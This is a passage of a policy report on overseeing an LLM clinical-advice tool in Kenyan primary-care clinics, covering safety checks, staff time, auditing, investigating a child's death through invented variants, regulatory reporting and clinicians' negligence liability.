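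### Pauses and rules the AI cannot cancel

A compulsory pause stops the officer from closing a visit until she has checked for certain danger signs. For a small child with a cough, she might have to record the breathing rate, the oxygen level and whether the child can drink. AI Consult's red pop-up is similar, but an officer can dismiss it immediately, and it appears only if the model triggers it.

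Neither Penda study tested a pause on its own, so its effect there is unknown. A hurried officer might type a plausible number to get past the screen. A pause works better if it requires an action that takes about as long to fake as to do, such as tapping the screen each time the patient breathes for a minute.

The record system can also use fixed rules to check for warning signs. For example, WHO's guidance on childhood illness treats 40 or more breaths a minute as fast for a child aged one to five, and fast breathing with a cough as a sign of possible pneumonia. A few lines of ordinary code can apply that rule and show a red alert whatever the LLM returns. AI Consult's red alert for missing vital signs is less dependable because it relies on the model to follow its instructions.

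Before it had an LLM, Penda used decision trees that gave reminders for common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, according to Korom and colleagues. Other improvement work took place at the same time and there was no comparison group, so the rise cannot be attributed to the decision trees alone. The trees also covered few conditions, which is why Penda moved to an LLM. A county can use both, with a short list of fixed rules for the illnesses that kill quickly and an LLM for everything else.

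In the invented case, the officer and the tool both missed a serious illness, so a check that depends on their disagreeing would not have helped. A compulsory breath count with a fixed rule could have flagged possible pneumonia without relying on the judgement of either, provided the child was already breathing fast at the visit. Some sick children do not breathe fast, and too many rules would bring back the constant alerts that Penda worked to reduce.

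### A doctor elsewhere

A remote doctor can supply some of the skill that the rules assume. The clinic sends the doctor only selected cases, such as those in which a danger sign is present, the officer rejects a red alert, or the officer's diagnosis differs from the tool's. The last criterion works only if the officer records her diagnosis before seeing the tool's.

There is little evidence on this design. The smaller clinic in the Kano study had a doctor available by video, but the study did not test what difference that made. A remote doctor would have to answer within minutes to be useful, and would still depend on the officer's description of the patient. Automation bias can also affect a doctor who sees the tool's advice, so it would be better to hide the advice until the doctor has given an opinion.

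A cheaper version is to phone the family the next day. Penda's system picks out patients with more severe symptoms, and clinicians in its call centre decide whom to ring. The child in the invented case died the night after the visit, so a call that morning might have come in time. But Penda's approach relies on someone noticing the severity at the visit. A county could instead call the parents of every child under two with a fever and a cough.

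### Auditing the cases where everyone agreed

Reviewing only cases where the officer and the tool disagreed misses those where both made the same mistake. Finding those requires reviewing a random sample of visits in which the tool raised no concern and the officer changed nothing. This audit usually comes too late to help the patient, but it lets the county estimate how often the check fails.

The choice of auditor matters. In early 2024, Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the older version of AI Consult. One case had too little information to judge. Of the other 99 responses, the team rated 85 good or outstanding and 14 neutral, and found none unsafe. A few months later, the panel of Kenyan doctors described above found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits.

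The difference between the two reviews is unlikely to be luck. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 99 would be 0.922⁹⁹, or about 1 in 3,000. Different definitions of harm are a more likely explanation than a change in the tool's instructions between the reviews, though that may have happened too. The panel, for example, counted omissions. A county should therefore write down what counts as an error before the audit begins, and have someone outside the clinic's management judge at least some of the cases.

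### Forty patients a day

If one officer sees 40 patients in an eight-hour day at 11 minutes each, she spends 440 of her 480 minutes on visits and has 40 left for everything else. This is optimistic, because 11 minutes is a median and a few long visits would raise the average.

The table shows what each design might add. The first two rows use timings from the trials. In the third, nine of the 40 patients are under five, the same share as in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues. The other assumptions are invented.

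| Design | Assumption | Officer's extra minutes a day | Other staff's minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis before advice | 57 seconds for every patient | 38 | 0 |
| Graded alerts | 0 to 3.4 minutes for every patient | 0 to 137 | 0 |
| Pause to count breaths | 1 minute for each of 9 young children | 9 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 3 alerts, 2 minutes each | 6 | 0 |
| Remote doctor | 2 calls, 10 minutes each | 20 | 20 |
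| Random audit | 2 visits, 5 minutes each | 0 | 10 |

The 57 seconds is the average difference between the two orders in the trial by Everett and colleagues. It could be due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds when they left out participants who had not followed the instructions. At that rate, committing first would add 61 minutes a day.

No officer has time to do all of this. Even if the graded alerts took no time, the designs together would need 73 minutes, and she has 40. If the alerts took 3.4 minutes per patient, she could see only 33 patients in eight hours, and seven would have to wait or go home. Some of those seven may be seriously ill, so a check that is too slow can also harm patients.

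The county could have the officer record her diagnosis before seeing the model's only for children under five, which would take about nine minutes. The breath counts, fixed rules and one remote call bring the total to 34 minutes, leaving her six minutes for lunch. It would be better to have an assistant count breaths and measure oxygen in the waiting room. This saves the officer time and puts the measurements in the record before she or the model produces a diagnosis.

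The remote doctor is less expensive than it may seem because clinics can share one. If each clinic needs 20 minutes a day, one doctor could in theory serve 24 clinics in an eight-hour day, though fewer in practice because calls would overlap. Two audited visits a day come to about 500 a year. If none of them involved a missed serious illness, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such misses would still be about 0.6%, by the rule of three.

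### Signs that the check has failed

A county can see some failures in its own usage data if the vendor records each alert, when it appeared, when the officer dismissed it and what she changed.

An acceptance rate close to 100% is a warning sign. The panel in the later Kenyan trial objected to about 4% of the red alerts, so an officer who follows more than about 96% of them is probably following some that she should reject. The same concern applies to a popular measure of success, the share of visits left in red. In the first Penda study, that share fell from 20% to zero among the clinicians who were best at clearing alerts. They may have become very good, or they may have learned to write notes that clear the alerts, and someone has to read a sample of the cases to find out.

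Clinicians may also respond too little to alerts. In the first month, those who could see the alerts left almost as many visits in red as those who could not. This was strong evidence that the alerts were having little effect, and Penda could detect it only because the tool was running silently for the comparison group. Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. Those who left the most visits in red improved at first and then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged.

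An override rate that never varies is also suspicious. An officer who is weighing the advice should reject more of it when it is bad, so her rate should change with the type of patient and after a model update. If she rejects one alert in ten every week, whatever the alerts contain, she may be working from habit. The health workers in Kano accepted about a third of the advice whether it was good or bad, which would look like healthy scepticism to anyone who saw only the overall rate.

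The easiest sign to measure is how quickly officers dismiss alerts. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 40-word alert takes ten seconds to read. An officer who closes it in two seconds has not read it, unless she has seen the same alert before. There is no established limit, so a county would have to set its own and look for officers whose dismissal times get shorter from month to month.

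Staff surveys are a poor substitute for these records. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. At Penda, clinicians rated only one in eight of the tool's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. A county could learn more by testing its officers every few months on a few written cases with planted errors, and could use the results to improve the tool and the training rather than to punish anyone.

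### Whether a weak check only moves the blame

A critic could object that much of this is for show. If an officer has neither the time nor the knowledge to catch the tool's errors, making her responsible for the final decision protects the county and the vendor rather than patients. When someone dies, the county and the vendor can point to her name in the record.

There is some evidence that telling physicians they are responsible does little on its own to make their diagnoses more accurate. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answer. Those told they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Those told they shared responsibility equally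 with the AI's developers were right 49.6% of the time, though that drop could be due to chance.

A fourth group, whose members saw reminders of their responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, did better, at 71.7%. Each group had only 24 physicians. Those in the fourth group also changed their answers more often than the control group, so part of the gain may have come from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice. Still, the result suggests that a reminder at the point of disagreement helps more than a general statement about who is responsible. Such a reminder would not appear, though, when the officer and the tool agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

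Imperfect checks still catch errors, roughly four in ten of them at Penda, and it would be a mistake to remove a check because it misses the rest.

This is a reason to keep the check, but counties shouldn't assume that it works. A county that knows its officers stop four in ten errors should plan for the other six, with fixed rules, a remote doctor or a better tool. The objection is valid for a county that has never measured this figure and gives its officers no time to disagree with the tool. There, a policy that "the clinician makes the final decision" determines whose name is on the record but does very little to protect children with pneumonia.

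## Investigating a death

The county in the invented case now has to explain a child's death. The officer's name is in the record, so an investigation could easily start and end with her. An investigator should secure the software's records first, because they are harder to obtain and easier to lose. The vendor may correct a fault within days, and the model developer may retire the model.

### The order of work

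1. Secure the records. On the day it learns of the death, the county asks the vendor for a complete copy and tells it to stop any automatic deletion. The vendor should repair nothing until that copy exists.
2. Rebuild the timeline, from the first symptoms at home to the death, using the software's time stamps, the clinic's paper registers and interviews. The officer and the mother should give their accounts before anyone shows them the log, because people tend to fit their memories to a document.
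3. Find the first point at which a different act would probably have saved the child. This may lie before the visit, for example if the clinic turned the mother away the previous day.
4. Classify the failure. Information may have been missing, the tool may have erred, the screen may not have shown its warning, the officer may have made a poor decision, or there may have been no drug or transport. Several of these can be true at once.
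5. Report the death to the regulator, the vendor and other clinics that use the tool.
6. Decide whether to suspend the tool.

The last two steps cannot wait for the others. More feverish children will arrive the next morning, so the county needs a provisional decision about the tool within a day or so.

### Records to keep

An investigator can do this only if the clinic's systems were already storing the necessary data. This table lists typical holders, based on how Penda, EasyClinic and OpenAI divided the work on AI Consult.

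| Record | What it can settle | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the officer typed, with the time of each entry and edit | Whether she wrote a finding during the visit or added it later | Vendor of the record system; the clinic's owner may have access |
| The exact text sent to the model at each review | Whether the model received the finding | Vendor |
| The tool's full response, with its colour, reason and suggested action | Whether it gave a warning | Vendor; the model developer may keep a copy for a time |
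| Model version, settings and instructions in force that day | Whether the error happens again when someone reruns the notes | Vendor; the developer knows the exact model |
| When each alert appeared and how long it stayed on screen | Whether the officer could have read it | Vendor |
| The officer's response, including any change to the notes | Whether she acted on it | Vendor and clinic's owner |
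| Later changes to the model, instructions or screen | Whether today's tool is the one she used | Vendor and developer |
| Staffing, queue, equipment and drug stocks that day | What she could realistically have done | Clinic's owner |

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's managers could view the inputs, outputs and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. Few county clinics will have such access. The vendor will hold most of the evidence and may itself be to blame, so the purchase contract should require it to hand over a full copy within a fixed time. The county also needs to keep the logs for at least as long as the family has to bring a claim.

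The log must show whether the tool was running for the officer involved. During the randomised trial in Kenya, a configuration error briefly switched on AI Consult for some officers who were not supposed to have it, causing 45 of the protocol violations that Agweyu and colleagues recorded. They also could not link 13 visits to any electronic record. The system removed names and other identifiers before sending notes to the model, so a model developer could not find a child's visit by name. The record system therefore has to store a number that connects the visit to each request.

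An investigator who has the exact text, instructions and settings can rerun the tool on the same visit. The trial used GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and at a low value they are similar but not always identical, so one rerun proves little. If the tool misses the pneumonia in 95 of 100 reruns, the fault is systematic and other children are at risk. If it misses it in two, the child was unlucky, although a fault that occurs in 2% of such visits is still serious in a busy network. This test is possible only until the developer shuts the model down, as OpenAI will soon do with GPT-4o.

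### How the Kenyan trial reviewed 33 serious events

The trial followed a formal procedure to investigate its 27 hospitalisations and six deaths. Research assistants who did not work for Penda used follow-up calls to identify possible events, and staff checked clinical records where necessary. An experienced physician on the study team reviewed each case with the principal investigator. The independent panel of family physicians then decided whether the tool had caused the event. Penda also carried out internal reviews, but these did not influence the panel's decisions.

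The investigators had to report each serious event to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning of it. A detailed report followed within five working days. The board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

A county could copy most of this, including the 48-hour limit and the use of reviewers who do not work for the clinic. One weakness is that a finding of "no causal link" does not settle whether a better tool would have prevented the death. Korom and colleagues asked more useful questions about the safety reports in the earlier study: whether the tool was responsible for the harm, failed to prevent it, or gave a warning that the clinician did not see or follow.

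Reviewers also need protection from hindsight, since a fast breathing rate looks much more alarming to someone who knows the child died. The trial's panel judged treatment failures without seeing the tool's output. An investigator could go further and mix the dead child's notes with those of several similar children who recovered, have a clinician judge them all, and only then open the tool's log.

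### The invented death in three variants

The child in the invented case was 14 months old and had a fever and a cough. The three variants below are also invented.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate in the notes | Blank | 52 a minute | 52 a minute |
| Tool's last response | Green | Green | Red: possible pneumonia, measure oxygen, refer |
| What the officer did next | Sent the child home | Sent the child home | Closed the alert after two seconds and sent the child home |
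| First missed chance in the clinic | Counting the breaths | Acting on the count | Acting on the count |
| Next missed chance | A warning about the blank field | A warning about the count | Following the warning |

In variant A, the log contains the child's age, the symptoms, an empty field for breathing rate and a green response. The child probably died of untreated pneumonia, which nobody recognised because nobody counted the child's breaths. Three of the 12 safety reports in the first Penda study describe similar cases, in which the clinician had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. Korom and colleagues concluded that the tool could not have changed the outcome in those cases. That conclusion does not necessarily apply to a missing breathing rate, because AI Consult's instructions call for a red alert when vital signs are missing. If the county's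 tool had the same instruction, its green response was a second failure.

The officer may also have counted the breaths but not typed the number. If the clinic uses AI software to write notes from the conversation, the software may have left the number out, so the investigator needs the recording. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened an inquiry into such software in hospitals (*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*). According to Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS*, the inquiry will examine how the software may contribute to harm and who is accountable for its safety, with findings due in summer 2027.

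A post-mortem could confirm pneumonia and give some idea of how advanced it was, but it could not replace the missing breath count. If the illness was at an early stage, the child may have been breathing normally at the visit, and a careful examination might have found nothing.

In variant B, the log contains a breathing rate well above WHO's limit of 40 breaths per minute for a child of this age, but the response was green. The investigator first has to check whether the text sent to the model included that rate. The officer may have typed it after the last review, or the record system may have failed to pass it on. In either case, replacing the model would not fix the problem. If the model did receive the rate, reruns can show how often it gives a green response despite such a rate.

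Two separate failures contributed to the death in this variant. The officer and the tool both had the child's breathing rate, and a correct response from either might have prevented the death. Without a post-mortem, the disease is uncertain, because severe malaria and sepsis can also make a child breathe fast. But any of these illnesses would have justified sending the child to hospital, so the investigator can often identify the missed referral as the failure without being sure of the diagnosis.

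In variant C, the log records the red alert, when it appeared and closed, and that the notes did not change afterwards. The immediate failure is that the child did not go to hospital. The log cannot show the officer's reasons, although this looks like the clearest case against her. Korom and colleagues give three explanations for an alert left unresolved: the clinician did not see it, did not read it, or chose not to act on it. The alert was on screen for two seconds, which suggests that she did not read it. She might also have told the mother to go to hospital without writing this down, and the mother might not have had the fare. Only interviews can establish whether this happened. A post-mortem would help to show whether the disease was still treatable when the alert appeared.

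Many families will refuse a post-mortem, and many districts have no pathologist. A common substitute is a verbal autopsy, a structured interview with relatives about the child's last illness. It can distinguish an injury from an infection fairly well, but it is much less reliable at telling pneumonia from malaria, which is the distinction needed here.

### Would the child have lived?

To win compensation for negligence, a family normally has to prove both that someone was negligent and that the negligence caused the death. Courts in common-law countries, including Kenya, usually decide causation with the "but for" test. They consider whether the patient would probably have survived without the negligence, meaning a chance of survival above 50%.

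Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee, an English case from the 1960s, shows how hard it can be for a family to prove that negligence caused a death. A night watchman who had been vomiting came to a casualty department, and the doctor sent him home without examining him. He died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor negligent but rejected the claim because the man would probably have died even with proper care.

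A child who arrives at the clinic too late is in the same position. If nothing could have saved the child by then, the officer's mistake, the tool's silence and the vendor's poor testing all fail the test, and the family cannot recover from any of them for the death. A missing drug can have the same effect. If the only hospital within reach had no suitable antibiotic, a perfect referral might have changed nothing. (The county may still have to answer for the empty shelf, but that is a different failure.)

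Even without such a clear obstacle, the chances can multiply to below half. Suppose that a warning in variant B would have led the officer to refer the child with a probability of 90%, that the family would have reached the hospital in time with a probability of 80%, that the hospital would have had oxygen and the right antibiotic with a probability of 80%, and that treatment would have worked with a probability of 85%. Then:

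- chance of survival with a warning = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 49%

Each step was likely on its own, but survival was unlikely because it required all of them. If the hospital had been certain to have the drugs and oxygen, the result would have been 61% and the family would have passed the test. The hospital's drug stock record may therefore matter as much as anything in the software's log. These numbers are invented, and judges rarely multiply probabilities like this. A judge who treated each step as proved if its probability was above 50% could find for the family on the same facts.

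The result of the test also depends on which alternative the investigator compares with the real events. In variant B, if the county had never bought the tool, the officer would probably have sent the child home anyway, so the tool did not make things worse. If the county had bought a tool that worked, the child might have lived. A vendor will prefer the first comparison and a family the second. Reporting both is sensible, because the first shows whether the tool added a danger and the second shows whether it did what it was bought to do.

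The vendor could also argue that the officer would have ignored a warning. Her past responses to similar alerts are evidence of whether she would have. In the Kenyan trial, officers acted at least in part on most of the justified red alerts, but an officer who follows only part of an alert may not refer the patient.

An investigation should record a failure even if the patient would have died without it. If the child in variant A would have died anyway, the clinic still sent home a child with a cough without counting breaths, and the next child with a cough may arrive early enough to be saved.

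### Whether to switch the tool off

Suspending the tool after a death carries its own risk, because clinicians lose the warnings that prevent other errors. In the review of real visits at Penda, the tool removed risks more often than its harmful advice ended up in the notes. A county should therefore look for the smallest change that removes the danger.

In variant A, the county could leave the tool on and require a breath count for young children with a cough. In variant B, if the miss recurs in reruns, it could remove the green check mark for these children and add a fixed rule for fast breathing. If the vendor cannot make those changes within a day or two, suspending the tool for this age group is safer. In variant C, the tool gave the right warning, and switching it off would make the clinic more dangerous. If the county does not yet know which variant applies, it should immediately tell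 officers to ignore a green check mark for any young child with a cough.

It should also search the log for other children with a fast breathing rate and a green response in the past few days, and telephone their families, because some of the children may still be ill at home. Neither the vendor nor the official who chose the tool should make these decisions.

### Where the report goes

Several African regulators already accept reports of harm from medical devices. South Africa has a standard form, explained in SAHPRA's *Guideline for Completing Medical Device Adverse Event Form* (2024). According to the regulator's *Medical Devices Adverse Events & FSCA FAQs*, reports should describe what went wrong and any harm, and users should keep the device and its packaging. The company that holds the device's licence must pass reports to the manufacturer. For software, the equivalent of keeping the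 device and packaging is keeping the copy of the version, instructions and log from the first step.

Fear of blame can discourage reporting. Under the *MDs IVDs RPs Adverse Events Reporting Guideline* from NAFDAC, Nigeria's regulator, a report is neither an admission of liability nor a conclusion that the device caused the harm. A clinic can therefore report within days, before it knows the cause.

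Kenya's position is less clear. Kenya Law's *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules* (2022) apply to health technologies used in care and define medical devices to include software. But the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which enforces the rules, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. The board has since produced a guideline on registering medical device software, according to a presentation published by IMDRF (2025), an international forum of device regulators. A county that is unsure whether the rules cover its tool should report the death anyway, since at worst the board will reply that they do not.

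The regulators receive few reports of any kind. The Star (2024), a Kenyan newspaper, gives these figures for July 2023 to June 2024:

- 1,244 suspected drug reactions
- 315 events after vaccination
- 562 medication errors
- 94 drug reactions reported by the public

The Kenyan board received 32,833 adverse event reports from 2011 to 2025, according to Citizen Digital's *Viagra, HIV kits, Truvada among fake health products in Kenyan market*. That is about 2,200 a year, or six a day for the whole country, and the board itself complained of a poor reporting culture. Its list of reports has no category for devices. Rwanda FDA (2026) received 1,678 safety reports between January 2024 and July 2025, of which 692 concerned medicines and 986 concerned vaccines, so none concerned devices.

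Devices can be unsafe even when staff file few safety reports. At Penda, staff filed only 12 during the first study, or one for about every 3,300 visits, although physicians found errors in many of the notes they reviewed. A clinic without Penda's quality team would presumably report problems even less often.

The reports that do arrive may not get quick attention. Apiyo, Ekeocha and colleagues studied Kenya's mix of online reports and paper forms and found that it recorded events long after they happened. In the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Pharmacy and Poisons Board* (2025), the board's acting chief executive says late funding led the board to postpone or scale down several plans, including expanding its monitoring of products already in use. A county should therefore also warn the vendor and neighbouring counties directly.

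### Coroners and AI evidence

Lawyers in England are already advising hospitals on what coroners, the officials who investigate sudden or unexplained deaths, may want to know about AI. In its guide *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026), the law firm Hill Dickinson expects questions about who designed and validated the tool, which clinicians relied on it, and how closely they were supposed to check it. The firm advises hospitals to preserve audit trails, version histories, risk assessments and usage logs.

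An inquest also needs a witness who can explain the tool. The officer knows what she saw on the screen but not why the model produced it. The vendor knows the instructions, and the developer knows the model, but its engineers may be abroad and even they may be unable to explain a particular answer. Hill Dickinson suggests that coroners may need expert evidence. Sell-Peters and Staphnill point out in *AI in inquests* that inquests often go without it because the coroner's court has to pay. In one inquest they describe, into a death after heart surgery, AI was used after the coroner had not permitted an expert. Rerunning the dead patient's notes through the tool costs less than a full expert analysis, is easier for a family to understand, and shows how often the tool fails, even if nobody can explain why.

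Coroners in England and Wales must write a report when an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths, and the Chief Coroner's Office's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* sets a 56-day period for responses. Such a report could alert the whole country to a problem with a tool found at one hospital. But guidance from the Chief Coroner's Office (2026) describes these reports as secondary to the inquest, and coroners have no duty to gather evidence on wider matters just to support one. A coroner investigating one child's death might never learn that the same tool missed pneumonia elsewhere. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, also lists poor incident reporting and weak record-keeping among the problems that recur in coroners' reports, so evidence may be missing even for the death being investigated.

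### Patterns that one clinic cannot see

Suppose a fault in a tool leads to one death in every 20,000 visits. A clinic that sees 40 patients a day on 300 days a year has 12,000 visits, so it can expect 0.6 such deaths a year. In any one year, it has a 55% chance of seeing none and only a 12% chance of seeing two or more. Most clinics would therefore have nothing to investigate, and most of the rest would have a single case with a plausible local explanation, such as a tired officer or a patient who arrived late. Across 50 clinics, the same fault would lead to about 30 deaths a year.

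The review of harmful advice at Penda shows the value of combining records. The 37 cases in which the tool failed to mention a dangerous illness came from 16 clinics, an average of between two and three per clinic, which is too few for any one of them to recognise a pattern.

Pooling matters more for AI than for many other hazards because patients are less able to raise the alarm. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), from the Duke-Margolis health policy institute, notes that patients and families are often the first to detect safety problems, and that existing monitoring struggles to detect those involving AI. A mother who can see a rash after an injection cannot see a green check mark on the officer's screen, and may not know that the clinic uses AI.

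England's safety investigator has pooled its past reports to look for harm linked to electronic records. Clinical Services Journal's *Review highlights ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems* describes the case of a four-year-old girl who received five wrong doses of a blood thinner after staff entered the prescription incorrectly. The system did not detect the error, which contributed to bleeding around her brain. Investigators who saw only this case might treat it as a typing mistake, but comparing it with others provides evidence about how the software handles such mistakes.

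Deaths alone would be too few, and would come too slowly, to reveal problems with AI tools in clinics. Clinics could pool records of every case in which a patient died, went to hospital or came back sicker within two weeks, along with the tool's last response. They would also need the total number of similar visits, because 30 deaths among children who got a green response are hard to interpret unless we know how many children got one. Clinics should also record the model version for all of these visits, or the average across versions will hide a fault in one of them.

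The vendor is best placed to do this because its records cover every customer, but it has a commercial reason not to publicise what it finds. A health ministry could require it to send the pooled data to the regulator. Advice published by IMDRF (2024) already recommends that African regulators directly notify health facilities that use an unsafe device. To do so for an AI tool, a regulator would need a list of the clinics that use it and the version each one runs.

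## Deciding whether the clinician is at fault

An investigation may show that the officer could have saved the child, but that alone does not make her negligent, because competent clinicians also miss things. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* separates an understandable miss from a negligent one, and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on why juries struggle with the difference. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, even a lay person can see it, and the specialist's failure to spot it looks inexcusable.

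### What the family must prove

To win a negligence claim against the officer, the family has to show that each of these is more likely than not:

1. She owed the child a duty of care.
2. She breached that duty by giving care below the standard the law requires.
3. The breach caused the death.
4. The family suffered a loss for which the law allows compensation.

When a clinic's patient has died, the duty of care and the loss are rarely in doubt, and the "but for" test governs causation. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the clinician breached that duty.

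English courts use two tests to decide whether a clinician breached her duty of care, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Under Bolam (1957), a clinician is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts. Bolitho (1997) lets a judge reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. Kenyan law grew out of English common law, and Kenyan judges often apply Bolam, although modern English decisions do not bind them.

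### The standard for a clinical officer

A court compares a clinician with others who do the same kind of job. In Van Wyk v Lewis in 1924, South Africa's appeal court used the general level of skill in the practitioner's own branch of the profession as the standard. By that reasoning, the officer in the invented case has to match a reasonably competent clinical officer, not a paediatrician.

The standard does not drop because she qualified last month or had a bad night. Berz gives the reason: a common standard lets patients rely on a baseline of care without asking about each clinician's experience. But several things affect what the standard demands in a particular clinic:

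- **Limits of training.** An officer who cannot tell what is wrong should refer the patient or ask someone more senior if she can. Treating a patient beyond her competence may itself be negligent.
- **Equipment and time.** A court should not blame her for failing to measure oxygen if the clinic has no oximeter. Counting breaths needs only a watch.
- **Guidelines.** English judges treat these as evidence of reasonable practice, and a clinician who departs from one has to explain why. A Kenyan court would probably look at the national paediatric protocols and WHO's guidance in a similar way.

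Under WHO's guidance, a child with a cough and fast breathing can go home with an oral antibiotic and advice on when to return, provided the child can drink, has enough oxygen in the blood and shows no other danger sign. Sending a child with these symptoms home is therefore not necessarily a breach, but it probably is if the clinician gave no treatment or did not check for danger signs.

The tool could raise what a court expects of the officer. English courts hold a defendant to relevant knowledge she actually had, even if it goes beyond what an ordinary member of her profession would know. So if the officer read the tool's warning and ignored it, that counts against her. If she never read it, the court has to decide whether a competent officer in that clinic would have read it.

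### When the duty of care permits or requires AI

According to Berz, a clinician may use a diagnostic AI only if it has regulatory approval and suits the patient. The patient should also know about the tool if it plays a meaningful part in the diagnosis. Using an unapproved device can be strong evidence of negligence.

Clinicians have a duty to use the tool only if an authoritative body has also endorsed it, as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does for some products in England. They must also have enough information about its purpose, training data and limits. Once all these conditions are met, a clinician who does not use the tool should have a good reason, not just general unease about AI. For example, the patient may have refused, or may be unlike the patients its makers designed it for.

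Berz adds that a clinician has no duty to follow a particular piece of advice unless she can understand in clinical terms why the tool gave it. Even then, she may depart from the advice, provided she considers it seriously and justifies her decision.

Berz thinks accuracy alone does not create such a duty, for two main reasons. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor in question. It can also do better on average while doing worse for the kinds of patients who were rare in its training data.

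The first reason is hard to reconcile with the common standard. If a court ignores a clinician's inexperience when she does badly, it is odd to make the family prove that the tool was better than her in particular. The second reason is stronger, especially in a rural Kenyan clinic whose patients may differ greatly from those in the data. Berz cites some US legal scholars who take the opposite view and expect malpractice law to require clinicians to use the machine once it is demonstrably better.

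Berz writes about English law and excludes generative AI, so her argument applies to an LLM tool only by analogy. On that analogy, a Kenyan officer would currently have no duty to follow AI Consult, because its approvals covered research and the device regulator considered the tool outside its scope. It is also not clear that the officer would be breaking the law by using it. AI Consult gives a reason for each alert, which an officer can check against the child in front of her, but that reason may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

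Having no duty to follow the tool would not excuse an officer for ignoring a correct warning. If a red alert shows that a child is breathing too fast, the officer already has a duty to act on fast breathing, however it is noticed.

### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Courts judge a decision by what the clinician could reasonably have known when she made it. Whether the AI was right matters mainly because it affects whether the patient is harmed. This table gives the likely position under the English approach.

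| | Clinician followed the advice | Clinician rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI was right** | Usually no harm and no claim. If the patient dies anyway, the care was probably reasonable. | Greatest legal risk. She needs a reason that made sense at the time. |
| **AI was wrong** | She has a defence if a competent colleague would also have relied on it, but a weak one if the patient's signs contradicted it. | Usually no harm. If her own plan also fails, the court judges that plan in the ordinary way. |

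Berz imagines a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour and a clinician who then orders no more tests. If a body like NICE has endorsed the tool, relying on it is reasonable at first sight. This defence weakens if the clinician ignored other evidence or used the tool on a kind of patient it was not meant for. When the possible harm is grave and the tool gives no reason the clinician can understand, she may have to investigate further.

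Hospitals can write stricter rules than this. A Shenzhen hospital's policy, set out in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, makes a clinician liable for any resulting harm if she overrides a correct AI recommendation or skips the required verification. It makes no exception for a clinician who had good reasons for the override but turned out to be wrong. This gives staff a strong incentive to accept every recommendation, including the bad ones that verification is meant to catch.

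Clinicians also worry about the lack of a rule. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist expects to be held liable for following wrong advice, and complains that the gap in Jordanian law makes every AI-assisted decision "feel like standing on sand".

### How mock jurors judge

With almost no verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the woman in every version. Participants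 then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the physician gave. (The German physicians' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

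| Who judged | Usual dose, AI agreed | Usual dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first US sample, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. In the second, the gain was only 0.42 points. Physicians in the German sample did not clearly penalize a colleague for giving the usual dose against the AI's advice, but they judged a colleague who gave the unusual dose more harshly when the AI had not supported it.

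Kenya has no juries in civil cases, and judges hear from expert witnesses, so the German physicians' ratings may be the best available guide. However, those physicians came from four university hospitals and judged a single cancer case. They gave their lowest average rating to the physician who departed from both the usual dose and the AI's advice, but the gap between that physician and one who departed only from the AI's advice could be due to chance. An officer who follows the national guideline against the tool's advice may therefore be less likely to be found at fault than one who disregards both, but the experiment does not establish this.

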